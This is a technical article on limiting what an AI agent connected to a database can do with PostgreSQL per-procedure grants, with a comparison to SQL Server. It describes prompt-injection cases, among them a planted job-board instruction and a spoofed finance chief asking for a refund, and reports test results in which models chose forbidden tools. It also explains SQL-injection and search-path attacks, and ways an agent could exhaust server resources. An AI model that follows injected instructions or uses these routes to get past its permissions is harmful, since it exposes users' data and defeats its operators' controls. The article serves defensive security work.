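# Can database permissions contain an AI agent's queries? Per-procedure grants and the risks that remain

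## How a database decides what a connected AI agent may do

A per-procedure grant is a database permission that lets a login run one named program stored in the database, without direct rights to the tables that the program reads or changes. Administrators have long used these grants to limit what an application can do with its connection. Companies now also connect databases to AI agents. In an agent, a large language model (a system that generates text) chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending a message, and other software carries them out. Whether per-procedure grants can contain an agent depends on where the permission checks happen and what each one examines.

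The databases discussed here are mostly relational, meaning they keep data in tables of rows and columns and take commands in a language called SQL. A connector links the model to the database. It is often a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server sends the client software each tool's name, description and typed list of parameters, and the client passes these on to the model (Bogliolo, 2026, *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection*).

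### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks a web shop's support agent when a parcel will arrive.

1. The agent software assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's question. A rule at this stage ("look up only this customer's orders") is a piece of text, and it works only as far as the model follows it.
2. The model produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments.
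3. The connector receives the call. It is ordinary software, so it can compare the name with a list, check the types of the arguments or reject some kinds of SQL. It also holds the database login.
4. The database authenticates the login when the connection opens. For each statement it then compares the tables and procedures involved with the privileges of the connected role. Where the tables have row-level security, which is a set of rules about the rows a role may see or change, it applies those as well. A statement that fails the comparison produces an error.
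5. The result goes back through the connector into the model's context, and the model writes a reply.

The database identifies each request by its role and usually has no information about the person behind it. If a thousand customers use the agent through one login, all their requests arrive under the same identity unless the connector adds something to tell them apart. The database also has no control over the rows once step 5 begins.

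### Roles, privileges and PUBLIC

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, controls access through roles, privileges and ownership. Other engines share these concepts, sometimes under other names. A role is the identity under which a connection runs. A privilege is permission to do one kind of thing to one object, for example SELECT (read) on the table of orders. The role that creates an object normally owns it and starts with every privilege on it. The owner can also alter or drop the object, and no one can revoke that right separately from ownership, according to PostgreSQL's *Privileges* chapter. Superusers skip the privilege checks. Careful grants therefore cannot contain an agent that logs in as a superuser or as the owner of the tables.

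For every other role, privileges add up. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT* reference page, a role has the privileges granted to it directly, those granted to the roles it belongs to, and those granted to PUBLIC, the implicit group of all roles, including roles created later. No entry can subtract a privilege, so if PUBLIC may run a procedure, the agent can still run it after that permission is revoked from its own role.

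With the INHERIT option, a member of a group role has the group's privileges automatically. With the SET option, a member can switch to the group role with the SET ROLE command. SET is on by default when an administrator grants a membership. A login whose direct grants look harmless can therefore read every order in the shop because someone once added it to a group for staff.

PUBLIC matters because it has some privileges by default. It can connect to a new database and create temporary tables there, and it has EXECUTE on new functions and procedures. It has no privileges on new tables.

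### Stored procedures and whose rights they use

A stored procedure is a named program kept in the database. The term here includes functions, which differ mainly in how a caller invokes them. A caller needs the EXECUTE permission on the procedure and the USAGE privilege on the schema, the named container that holds the procedure.

EXECUTE settles who may start the program. A separate property settles whose privileges the program has while it runs. Under invoker's rights it has the caller's, and under definer's rights it has those of the role that owns or defined it. In PostgreSQL the choice is a single word:

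```sql
CREATE FUNCTION count_orders_invoker() RETURNS bigint LANGUAGE sql
  SECURITY INVOKER RETURN (SELECT count(*) FROM orders);
```

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION count_orders_definer() RETURNS bigint LANGUAGE sql
  SECURITY DEFINER RETURN (SELECT count(*) FROM orders);
```

If a role has EXECUTE on both functions but no privilege on the orders table, its call to the first fails because the caller may not read orders. Its call to the second returns a number, provided that the function's owner may read them. Per-procedure grants depend on this second behaviour, which lets the role get a count of orders without being able to list them. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* page gives invoker's rights as the default, so whoever writes a procedure has to specify definer's rights. The same page warns that functions with definer's rights need care because they run with the owner's privileges.

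PostgreSQL's default grant of EXECUTE to PUBLIC has drawn complaints. In *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?*, a discussion thread opened by Trocinski, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that invoker's-rights functions pose no security concern, since they do nothing that callers could not do themselves. He argued that nobody writes a definer's-rights function unless some other role is meant to call it, though PUBLIC may be too wide a group. This defence is fair for a database whose users are colleagues, but less reassuring when an agent is connected, because the agent's role can call any definer's-rights function that a programmer later adds for an unrelated purpose, until someone revokes the default grant.

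### Raw SQL access and fixed-call access

What an agent can do with the same grants depends on what the connector accepts. Under raw SQL access, the agent writes its own SQL and sends it to the connector. Bogliolo describes the usual form, a single tool called execute_sql whose only parameter is a query. Under fixed-call access, the agent picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and the connector makes a database call that a programmer wrote beforehand. One of Bogliolo's examples is a tool that returns a summary of a customer's account.

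The example is a PostgreSQL role with EXECUTE on three procedures and no rights on tables, in a database that otherwise keeps its default settings. The right-hand column applies if the connector works as its programmer intended.

| | Raw SQL access | Fixed-call access |
|---|---|---|
| The three procedures | Any arguments, any number of times, alone or inside larger queries | Any arguments that the tools accept |
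| Other functions open to PUBLIC | Within reach | Out of reach, unless a tool calls them |
| Temporary tables | The agent can create them | Out of reach |
| Names of tables and procedures | Readable in the system catalogs, the database's own inventory | Out of reach, unless a tool returns them |
| Roles the login may switch to | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Heavy computation | The agent can write its own | Only what the tools can cause |

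Fixed-call access is the narrower of the two, but its extra limits depend on the connector's code. If that code pastes an argument into SQL text instead of passing it as a separate value, the agent may be able to use the argument to run its own SQL. The left-hand column then applies, and only the role's permissions limit what the agent can do.

Narrow tools need not make an agent less useful. Bogliolo tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on seventeen tasks using a sample film-rental database. The models averaged 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1 with raw SQL and 0.939 with five purpose-built tools. They averaged only 0.605 with thin tools that mostly mirrored the tables, so the gain came from how the tools were designed. The best models of late 2026 write far better SQL, so the gap is probably much smaller for them. The purpose-built tools also suited the test questions,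 and an analyst with an unforeseen question would find them useless.

### Prompt injection

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes prompt injection as malicious data, embedded in content that a model processes, that makes the model perform unauthorised actions. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, but a model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the text of a retrieved row as one stretch of text.

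An attacker does not have to be the person using the assistant. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user enters the malicious instruction, from indirect ones, in which someone plants it in data that the model will read later. In the paper's example of an indirect attack, an attacker posts a vacancy on a job board with a description that includes an order to answer that no jobs are available. When a job seeker then asks an innocent question, the query rightly passes every database check and returns the latest vacancies, but the model reads the planted instruction and reports that there are none.

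Developers can train models to resist such text, or add warnings to the prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class both as heuristics, which help but guarantee nothing, and point out that computer vision researchers have not solved the similar problem of deliberately misleading images after more than a decade of work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks each, written to tempt them towards forbidden tools. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an agent meant only for analytics to issue an urgent refund. With a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, Qwen 2.5 7B still chose a forbidden tool in 37% of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B in 4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5%. None of the models did so when a proxy outside the model hid the forbidden tools and checked each call again.

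That zero follows from the design and needed no experiment. The other figures should be read with caution because all three models are small by current standards and the test forced them to pick a tool. A further test let the models decline, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Under the prompt alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call 99% of the time, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. A good model may do well, but an operator still cannot derive a limit from that.

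### The confused deputy

The difficulty is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

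Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own licence. The compiler had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces the program to use it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The support agent fits it closely, since it has the shop's login and acts on a stranger's words. A definer's-rights procedure is also a deputy, but its code is fixed, so a caller can influence it only through a few arguments.

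A permission check in the database still works when someone deceives the model, because it does not use the conversation as an input. It only compares a role and a statement with a list of grants. A customer who claims to be the finance chief may change what the model sends, but this does not change the role's privileges. Because the check ignores the conversation, it also allows any call the role is permitted to make, no matter who prompted it.

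Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* illustrates this with a chat agent that may read a whole table of orders through execute_sql. A malicious customer can trick the agent into returning other people's orders, and telling it to enforce the access rules is "typically not sufficient". The guide instead recommends a narrow tool for looking up an active order, in which software outside the agent's control sets the customer's identity. This partly resembles Hardy's remedy, in which the user hands over a token that both identifies the file and carries the permission to write to it. In both designs, the deputy no longer applies its broad authority to any name a user supplies.

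### What it would mean to contain an agent

It is safest to assume that an attacker can make the agent send anything its connection accepts. With raw SQL access, that means any text, and with fixed-call access, it means calls to any available tool, with any arguments and in any order. This assumption is pessimistic for models that resist most attacks, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success and attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

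Under that assumption "contain" splits into four questions:

- Can the agent go beyond the named operations? Per-procedure grants address this one directly, and the answer depends on the whole sum of privileges, PUBLIC and memberships included.
- Can it reach the wrong rows? EXECUTE on a procedure that takes an order number covers every order number. The limit has to come from row-level security, from the procedure's own code or from an identity that the agent cannot set.
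- Can it pass data to the wrong person? An agent may read an address quite properly and then put it in someone else's reply, or in a link that carries it to an outside server when a user clicks.
- Can it cause harm by a route that the grants do not cover? Permitted calls can be numerous or slow enough to exhaust the server. The agent may find a second password with wider rights, the database engine may have a flaw in its own checks, and a hosting provider's management interface may be able to delete the database without any SQL.

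## A PostgreSQL role allowed to run only three functions

In this example, a web shop's support agent has three jobs: looking up the status of an order, listing the open support tickets and replying to a ticket. The shop's database, shopdb, has four tables in a schema called shop.

| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| customers | customer_id, name, email, address |
| orders | order_id, customer_id, status, total |
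| tickets | ticket_id, customer_id, subject, body, state, replies |
| payment_tokens | customer_id, token |

A payment token is a code that lets the shop charge a saved card. The replies column holds a list of text strings. A role named shop_admin owns the tables, and the shop's programmers use it when they add ordinary functions. The agent will connect as a new role, shop_agent, which may call get_order_status(order_id), list_open_tickets() and add_ticket_reply(ticket_id, body) but has no other access to the shop's schema.

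A superuser connected to shopdb runs the commands below in order. They are written for PostgreSQL 19 and also work on versions 15 to 18. According to TecAdmin, a site for system administrators, version 19 came out on 19 November 2026.

### Two roles

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_api NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 10;
```

The connector logs in as shop_agent, whose password the administrator sets separately. The connection limit stops a runaway agent from using up all the server's connections.

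The role shop_api cannot log in and exists to own the three functions. They will run with definer's rights, so a mistake in one of them can expose only what shop_api has permission to access. If shop_admin owned the functions, a faulty ticket function could read the payment tokens, although the setup would be simpler.

The administrator should never make shop_agent a member of shop_api, because the agent could then switch to the owner role and use that role's table rights directly.

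### Taking back what PUBLIC has

```sql
REVOKE TEMPORARY ON DATABASE shopdb FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public, shop FROM PUBLIC;
```

The commands have to name PUBLIC because shop_agent has these privileges only through PUBLIC. The first command stops the agent from creating temporary tables, which an attacker can use to make a carelessly written function use the wrong table.

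The second is for older databases. Before version 15, PostgreSQL let every role create objects in the `public` schema by default. Misch's *Revoke PUBLIC CREATE from public schema, now owned by pg_database_owner* changed that default, but upgraded databases keep their old grants, so one created on version 12 may still let every role create objects there.

The third command covers functions and procedures that already exist. Some may come from extensions, optional add-ons that often put their functions in the public schema. The dblink extension, for example, opens connections to other databases, which a support agent doesn't need.

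Any of the three commands can break other software. For example, a nightly report that uses temporary tables will fail until the administrator grants TEMPORARY to the report's role. Finding such programs before running the commands can prevent these failures.

PUBLIC also has CONNECT on every database on the server unless someone has revoked it. A PostgreSQL connection stays in one database, so the agent cannot switch to another by sending SQL. Someone who stole the agent's password could still log in to the other databases. The administrator can prevent that by revoking CONNECT on them from PUBLIC.

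### Functions that do not exist yet

```sql
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_api, shop_admin
  REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTIONS FROM PUBLIC;
```

This command closes new functions to PUBLIC from the start. The word FUNCTIONS includes procedures here.

An ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES command that revokes EXECUTE from PUBLIC has no effect if it includes IN SCHEMA, which many people add to limit the change to one schema. PostgreSQL reports no error. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* page, the defaults for a schema are added to the global ones. PUBLIC's EXECUTE privilege is a global default, so a revoke for one schema can't remove it. Such a revoke can only undo an earlier default grant for the same schema.

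Johnston posted a short script showing the problem in *Alter Default Privileges Does Not Work For Functions*. It creates a role, revokes the default for the public schema, creates a function and then calls it as the new role. The call succeeds. It fails only after a REVOKE on all existing functions in the schema. Tom Lane replied that Johnston had not read the manual very closely. The mistake is evidently easy to make, because Johnston (2025) had to explain the same rule to another user in *Understanding ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES Behavior in PostgreSQL*.

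A second gap is that the setting applies only to functions the named roles create themselves, not to those created by their members. If maria, a member of shop_admin, creates a function while connected as maria, PUBLIC gets EXECUTE on it. Changing the function's owner to shop_admin afterwards does not help, because default privileges apply only at creation. Programmers should switch to shop_admin before creating functions, or the administrator should run the command for every role that creates them.

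### What the owner role may touch

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA agent_api;
GRANT USAGE, CREATE ON SCHEMA agent_api TO shop_api;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent_api TO shop_agent;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO shop_api;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, status) ON shop.orders TO shop_api;
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, subject, body, state, replies),
      UPDATE (replies) ON shop.tickets TO shop_api;
```

The functions have their own schema, so shop_agent does not need USAGE on the schema with the tables. The table rights go to shop_api, column by column. It can read an order's status but not its total or customer, and it can change only the list of replies to a ticket. It has no rights on customers or payment_tokens.

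The update also needs SELECT on some columns. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* chapter explains that nearly every UPDATE has to read columns to find the right rows or compute the new values.

### The three functions and their grants

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL ROLE shop_api;

CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.get_order_status(order_id bigint)
RETURNS text
LANGUAGE sql STABLE SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
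BEGIN ATOMIC
  SELECT o.status FROM shop.orders AS o
  WHERE o.order_id = get_order_status.order_id;
END;

CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.list_open_tickets()
RETURNS TABLE (ticket_id bigint, subject text, body text)
LANGUAGE sql STABLE SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
BEGIN ATOMIC
  SELECT t.ticket_id, t.subject, t.body FROM shop.tickets AS t
  WHERE t.state = 'open'
  ORDER BY t.ticket_id LIMIT 100;
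END;

CREATE FUNCTION agent_api.add_ticket_reply(ticket_id bigint, body text)
RETURNS boolean
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
BEGIN ATOMIC
  UPDATE shop.tickets AS t
  SET replies = array_append(t.replies, add_ticket_reply.body)
  WHERE t.ticket_id = add_ticket_reply.ticket_id
    AND t.state = 'open'
    AND char_length(add_ticket_reply.body) <= 4000
  RETURNING true;
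END;

REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION
  agent_api.get_order_status(bigint),
  agent_api.list_open_tickets(),
  agent_api.add_ticket_reply(bigint, text) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION
  agent_api.get_order_status(bigint),
  agent_api.list_open_tickets(),
  agent_api.add_ticket_reply(bigint, text) TO shop_agent;
COMMIT;

REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA agent_api FROM shop_api;
```

The SET LOCAL ROLE line makes shop_api the creator, and hence the owner, of the functions.

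The search path is the list of schemas PostgreSQL searches when a name is given without one. Any session can change its own search path, and a function that doesn't set one uses the caller's. Each function here sets its path on entry, so changes the agent makes to its session don't affect it. The path contains only pg_catalog, PostgreSQL's own schema, followed by pg_temp, the schema for temporary objects, so the functions include the schema when they name the shop's tables.

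Another advantage of a body between BEGIN ATOMIC and END is that PostgreSQL parses it when someone creates the function, whereas it parses a body written as a text string at each execution. The table that get_order_status reads is therefore fixed before the agent calls the function.

The REVOKE repeats what the default privileges should already have done, in case the administrator forgot the earlier command or made the schema mistake. Running everything in one transaction hides the functions from other sessions until the commit, so PUBLIC can never call them. The last line removes the owner's right to create anything, which it needed only during setup. The administrator has to restore that right temporarily when the functions change.

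The grants list argument types because PostgreSQL lets several functions share a name if their argument types differ (overloading). Suppose a programmer later adds get_order_status(bigint, boolean), where the second argument controls whether the delivery address is also returned. PostgreSQL treats this as a separate function with its own privileges, so the existing grant to shop_agent does not cover it. But shop_agent could still call it if PUBLIC kept its default privilege to execute new functions. If the programmer also gives the new argument a default value, a call with only an order number becomes ambiguous and fails, which breaks the agent's existing tool.

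When only a function's body changes, the programmer should use CREATE OR REPLACE FUNCTION, which keeps the owner and grants, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. Dropping and recreating the function produces a new one with the default privileges.

### What the database then refuses

The following statements arrive over a connection as shop_agent. The fifth row assumes that the schema also contains a refund function meant for staff.

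| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT agent_api.get_order_status(1042);` | shipped |
| `SELECT * FROM shop.customers;` | ERROR: permission denied for schema shop |
| `SELECT * FROM customers;` | ERROR: relation "customers" does not exist |
| `DELETE FROM shop.orders;` | ERROR: permission denied for schema shop |
| `SELECT agent_api.issue_refund(1042);` | ERROR: permission denied for function issue_refund |
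| `CREATE TEMPORARY TABLE scratch (note text);` | ERROR: permission denied to create temporary tables in database "shopdb" |
| `CREATE TABLE public.scratch (note text);` | ERROR: permission denied for schema public |
| `SET ROLE shop_api;` | ERROR: permission denied to set role "shop_api" |

The shop_agent role lacks both USAGE on the shop schema and permission on the customers table itself. PostgreSQL checks the schema first and stops there. If someone later grants shop_agent USAGE on the schema, the query will still fail, with "permission denied for table customers". The third statement fails with a different error because shop is not on the session's search path, so PostgreSQL finds no table of that name.

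An administrator who applies these restrictions to an agent that is already running should also close its open connections. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, revoking USAGE on a schema does not completely prevent access to its objects, because existing sessions may have statements that looked up those objects before the change.

The agent can therefore perform only the three operations on the shop's tables. It can still request any order until the shop ties each call to a particular customer, but the functions limit which columns they return, so no order number will get it an address.

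These results also depend on PostgreSQL's own checks, which have had faults. Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) lists a flaw, fixed in November, that allowed the EXECUTE privilege to be bypassed on cast functions, which convert values from one type to another. It had the lowest severity score of the vulnerabilities fixed in that update, 3.1 out of 10.

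### What raw SQL access still permits

An agent with raw SQL access, connected as shop_agent, can still do the many things PostgreSQL allows any role with a session to do.

The agent can still call most built-in functions. These are in the schema pg_catalog, which the earlier REVOKE did not touch, and PUBLIC has EXECUTE on nearly all of them, except dangerous ones such as those that read server files. Most do arithmetic or handle text, but some have effects outside the query. The agent can create large objects, which PostgreSQL stores outside ordinary tables, and so fill the disk without rights on any table. It can also end other sessions of the same role, so if all customers' conversations share the login shop_agent, the agent in one conversation can end the database sessions of the others.

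Revoking EXECUTE on all the built-in functions would be impractical because the privilege also covers the operators built on them. A role without EXECUTE on the function behind the equals sign, for example, could not test whether two numbers are equal.

The role can also read the system catalogs, including entries for schemas on which it has no USAGE, according to PostgreSQL's chapter on privileges. The agent can learn that a table called payment_tokens exists and what its columns are called. It can also see PostgreSQL's estimate of the number of rows in each table, from which a competitor could work out roughly how many customers the shop has. The agent can read the source code of every function, including those it may not call, so programmers should keep passwords out of that code, along with rules such as the amount below which refunds need no approval.

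One of the built-in views lists current sessions, and a role can read the text of the statements its own sessions are running. If customers share a login, this includes statements from other customers' conversations. If the connector pastes the text of a reply into the SQL statement, an agent in another conversation may read it there. If the connector sends the text as a separate value, the view shows only a placeholder.

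The DO command runs an anonymous code block, a short program that the database executes once without storing it. The block has only the privileges of shop_agent, so it gets no closer to the tables, but it does give the agent loops and error handling. According to PostgreSQL's page on the command, a role needs USAGE on the block's language. PUBLIC has this by default for PL/pgSQL, the procedural language that comes installed, and an administrator can withdraw it:

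```sql
REVOKE USAGE ON LANGUAGE plpgsql FROM PUBLIC;
```

Existing PL/pgSQL functions keep working after this. Programmers who write new ones need the privilege themselves, because creating a function in the language also requires it.

Session settings are a weak point in many read-only setups. Suppose the shop also has an agent that writes sales reports, and the administrator sets default_transaction_read_only to "on" for its role. This makes the agent's transactions read-only by default, but the agent can turn the setting off with one statement. PostgreSQL's privilege for changing settings only affects those that normally require a superuser, so an administrator cannot use it to lock ordinary settings. The agent can also turn off statement_timeout, which cancels statements that run too long. An ordinary role can change its own stored defaults, which would remove the timeout from its future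 sessions too. It can also change its own password, which would lock the connector out at its next login.

It is much safer to give a reporting agent no privileges that allow writing to the shop's tables, or to connect it to a standby server, a continuously updated copy that accepts no writes regardless of session settings. Applications that keep the customer's identity in a session setting have a related problem, because an agent with raw SQL access can change that setting too.

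According to PostgreSQL's *LOCK* page, a role needs a privilege on a table to lock it with a command, and SELECT allows only the weakest lock. The shop_agent role has no table privileges, so it cannot lock the orders table this way. But it can open a transaction, call add_ticket_reply and leave the transaction open. The ticket's row then stays locked, and a member of staff who tries to close the ticket has to wait.

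Any role can also take advisory locks, which are locks on arbitrary numbers that programs use to coordinate. These use the same pool of memory as ordinary locks, and if the agent takes enough of them, the server can grant no more locks to anyone. The pool's size depends partly on a setting whose default doubled to 128 in version 19, according to TecAdmin, so an attacker needs more locks to exhaust the pool but can still do it.

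Finally, an agent can write a query that never finishes. The query needs no tables, because a built-in function can generate millions of numbers for it to combine with one another. PostgreSQL has no per-role quota for processor time.

| Still open with raw SQL access | What an administrator can do | With fixed-call access |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions | Revoke EXECUTE from PUBLIC on the few that matter | Gone |
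| Catalogs and function source | Little, since drivers and tools need them; keep secrets out | Gone |
| Anonymous code blocks | Revoke USAGE on the language | Gone |
| Ordinary session settings | Nothing reliable; use privileges or a standby server | Gone |
| The role's own password | Authenticate the connector with a certificate | Gone |
| Advisory locks | Revoke EXECUTE on the locking functions | Gone |
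| Row locks through permitted calls | End long transactions from outside the session | Brief, if each call is its own transaction |
| Heavy queries | Limit connections and temporary files; cancel from outside the session | Only as heavy as the three functions |

To cancel from outside, the connector, a connection pooler or a monitoring job under another role times each statement and stops any that runs too long. The temp_file_limit setting restricts the disk space that large sorts and joins can use for temporary files. An ordinary role cannot change this setting, so the agent cannot raise the limit.

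Fixed-call access eliminates most of the list. For an order lookup, the connector sends the fixed text `SELECT agent_api.get_order_status($1)` and passes the order number separately. The agent can still make ten thousand lookups in an hour, so the connector has to limit the rate. If the shop has a choice, it should use fixed calls and keep the grants, so that an error in the connector does not expose the tables.

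### How a badly written function undoes the scheme

A definer's-rights function is a hole that the administrator makes in the wall on purpose, and everything depends on its shape. Suppose the shop wants a ticket search, and a programmer writes a fourth function in PL/pgSQL around this statement:

```sql
-- Unsafe: the search term becomes part of the command
RETURN QUERY EXECUTE
  'SELECT ticket_id, subject FROM shop.tickets
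   WHERE subject ILIKE ''%' || term || '%''';
```

EXECUTE here is the PL/pgSQL statement that runs a string as SQL, not the privilege of the same name. The function builds the string by joining fixed text to the caller's search term. A quotation mark in the term can end the quoted part early, and PostgreSQL then reads the rest of the term as SQL. This is ordinary SQL injection, except that it happens inside the database and the injected SQL runs with the privileges of shop_api.

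The grants cannot prevent SQL injection inside the function, because the agent is allowed to call it. Fixed-call access cannot prevent it either, because even if the connector correctly passes the search term as a separate value, the function still turns that value into SQL. An agent that was never supposed to write SQL then has raw SQL access as the owner role, which has more rights than the agent's own role.

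The repair is to leave out the string:

```sql
RETURN QUERY
  SELECT t.ticket_id, t.subject FROM shop.tickets AS t
  WHERE t.subject ILIKE '%' || term || '%';
```

The term is now used only as a value to compare with. Some functions need to build SQL, for example to sort by a column the caller chooses, because PostgreSQL cannot accept a column name as a value. Such a function should check the argument against a short list of permitted columns and use the name from its own list.

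The harm an attacker could do through the unsafe version depends on which role owns the function. If shop_api owned it, the attacker could read every order's status and every ticket, overwrite the replies, and drop shop_api's functions or change their grants, but could not read the payment tokens. If shop_admin owned it, the attacker could read or delete all four tables. If a superuser owned it, the attacker would have full access to every database on the server, and probably to the machine's files as well, because superusers can run programs there.

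The other classic mistake is an unsafe search path. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* manual page gives the example of a function with definer's rights that checks a password against a table in the admin schema but refers to the table only as pwds. PostgreSQL searches the schema for temporary objects first unless the path lists it elsewhere, so a caller can create a temporary table called pwds and have the function check the password against that. Naming only the admin schema in the path doesn't prevent this, because PostgreSQL still searches the temporary schema first. The path has to end with pg_temp, which refers to the temporary schema, so that PostgreSQL searches it last.

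Albe, in *Documentation fix for CREATE FUNCTION*, questioned part of this advice because PostgreSQL no longer looks for functions in the temporary schema. Lane answered that temporary tables were enough to justify it, because a maliciously named one could at least stop the function from working, and could probably take control of it through triggers or rules, which are code attached to a table.

Temporary tables are just one way to plant a false name. CVE-2018-1058, a vulnerability that PostgreSQL's developers addressed on 1 March 2018, involved any schema where untrusted users could create objects. The PostgreSQL wiki's *A Guide to CVE-2018-1058* describes it as a Trojan horse attack. One user creates an object in a schema that PostgreSQL searches earlier, giving it the same name as an object that another user's queries rely on, and those queries then behave differently. If the other user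 is an administrator, the planted code runs with an administrator's rights. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2018-1058* record lists pg_dump, the standard backup program, among the affected software and gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

The 2018 release was mostly documentation. The developers could not simply fix the mechanism, because PostgreSQL is meant to find objects by their short names. Each site had to change its own grants and search paths, and the public schema did not get a safer default until version 15.

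*Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL*, by the PostgreSQL consultancy CYBERTEC, explains that writing out the schema of every table is not enough, because a function's code also uses operators and data types, and an attacker can plant those too. CYBERTEC advises setting a fixed search_path with pg_temp at the end, letting no untrusted user create objects in any schema, and revoking PUBLIC's EXECUTE privilege on all definer's-rights functions.

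The example does all of this. Its BEGIN ATOMIC bodies add some protection because PostgreSQL has resolved their names in advance, but the fixed path is still necessary. Eessaar points out in *SQL-standard function bodies and creating SECURITY DEFINER routines securely* that such a function may call other code that still depends on the path. In the shop, one example would be a trigger on the tickets table, which runs whenever add_ticket_reply changes a row. With the fixed path, a trigger that refers to its tables without schema names will usually fail with an error, which is inconvenient but safe.

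According to PostgreSQL's *Function Security* chapter, the strongest protection is tight control over who can define objects. The agent can now define almost nothing, but the shop's programmers can still define functions, and a single GRANT lets the agent run one. Someone should therefore read the body of each definer's-rights function before granting it to shop_agent, and again whenever it changes, because CREATE OR REPLACE FUNCTION leaves the grant in place.

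## The same restriction in SQL Server, MySQL, Oracle and Neo4j

All four engines below can let an agent run the shop's order lookup while denying it direct access to the tables, but they differ in how much a programmer's mistake exposes. In the PostgreSQL example, the unsafe ticket search gave an attacker the rights of the function's owner. The same mistake in SQL Server, Microsoft's relational database, normally produces only an error, because SQL Server uses a different mechanism to let a procedure access tables that its caller can't.

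### SQL Server: ownership chaining

Suppose the schemas shop and agent_api both belong to dbo, the built-in identity that owns nearly everything in most SQL Server databases. The administrator creates the lookup and grants it to the agent's role:

```sql
CREATE PROCEDURE agent_api.get_order_status @order_id bigint AS
  SELECT status FROM shop.orders WHERE order_id = @order_id;
GO
GRANT EXECUTE ON OBJECT::agent_api.get_order_status TO shop_agent;
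```

The procedure does not ask for definer's rights, and shop_agent has no permission on the orders table, yet the call succeeds:

1. SQL Server checks that shop_agent has EXECUTE on get_order_status.
2. The procedure refers to shop.orders, so SQL Server compares the owners of the two objects.
3. Both belong to dbo, so SQL Server reads the table without checking any permission on it.

This is ownership chaining. If the owners differed, SQL Server would check whether shop_agent itself may read the table, and would refuse access. In a longer chain, it compares each object's owner with the owner of the object before it. Microsoft's *Ownership Chains* gives an example in which Alex queries a view owned by Mary. That view draws on two more of her views, then on a view owned by Sam and a table owned by Joe. Alex needs permission on the first view, Sam's view and Joe's table, but not on Mary's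 other two views.

Sommarskog's *Packaging Permissions in Stored Procedures* demonstrates the mechanism with a test user who had no rights on a table but could add rows through a procedure. The call failed after Sommarskog gave the table a new owner, and worked again once the procedure had the same owner. Sommarskog then explicitly denied the user every right on the table, and the procedure still added a row. A DENY on payment_tokens would therefore not stop a dbo procedure from returning the tokens to the agent.

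This is weaker than the PostgreSQL example, where the functions' owner could read only a few columns. A procedure owned by dbo can read and change every table dbo owns. Microsoft acknowledges that chaining relies on owners foreseeing the full consequences of each grant, which they may not do in a complex production database.

Chaining covers only reading rows, changing rows and calling other procedures. For example, a procedure that empties a table with TRUNCATE fails unless the caller has the ALTER permission, which SQL Server always checks. Chaining also doesn't reach other databases unless an administrator has extended it, and it doesn't apply to metadata. Unlike in PostgreSQL, an agent with raw SQL access therefore cannot find payment_tokens in SQL Server's catalogs unless its role has a permission on that table.

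### When a SQL Server procedure assembles its own SQL

If the ticket search builds its SQL by joining the search term to a string, the ownership chain breaks. Sommarskog describes the assembled text as a nameless procedure without an owner of its own. SQL Server has no owner to compare, so it checks the caller's permissions on the table. Because shop_agent has none, legitimate searches fail along with injected SQL.

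One way around the failed search is the EXECUTE AS clause, which makes the procedure run as another identity, as Microsoft's *Customizing Permissions with Impersonation in SQL Server* explains. The shortest version, EXECUTE AS OWNER, makes the search work immediately, but if the owner is dbo, it also gives any injected SQL full control of the database. In Sommarskog's demonstration, a user who could only run procedures exploited such a search to join db_owner, the group with full rights in the database.

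A better version names an identity that can do very little:

```sql
CREATE USER ticket_reader WITHOUT LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.tickets (ticket_id, subject) TO ticket_reader;
GO
CREATE PROCEDURE agent_api.search_tickets @term nvarchar(100), @newest bit
WITH EXECUTE AS 'ticket_reader' AS
  DECLARE @sql nvarchar(max) =
    N'SELECT ticket_id, subject FROM shop.tickets
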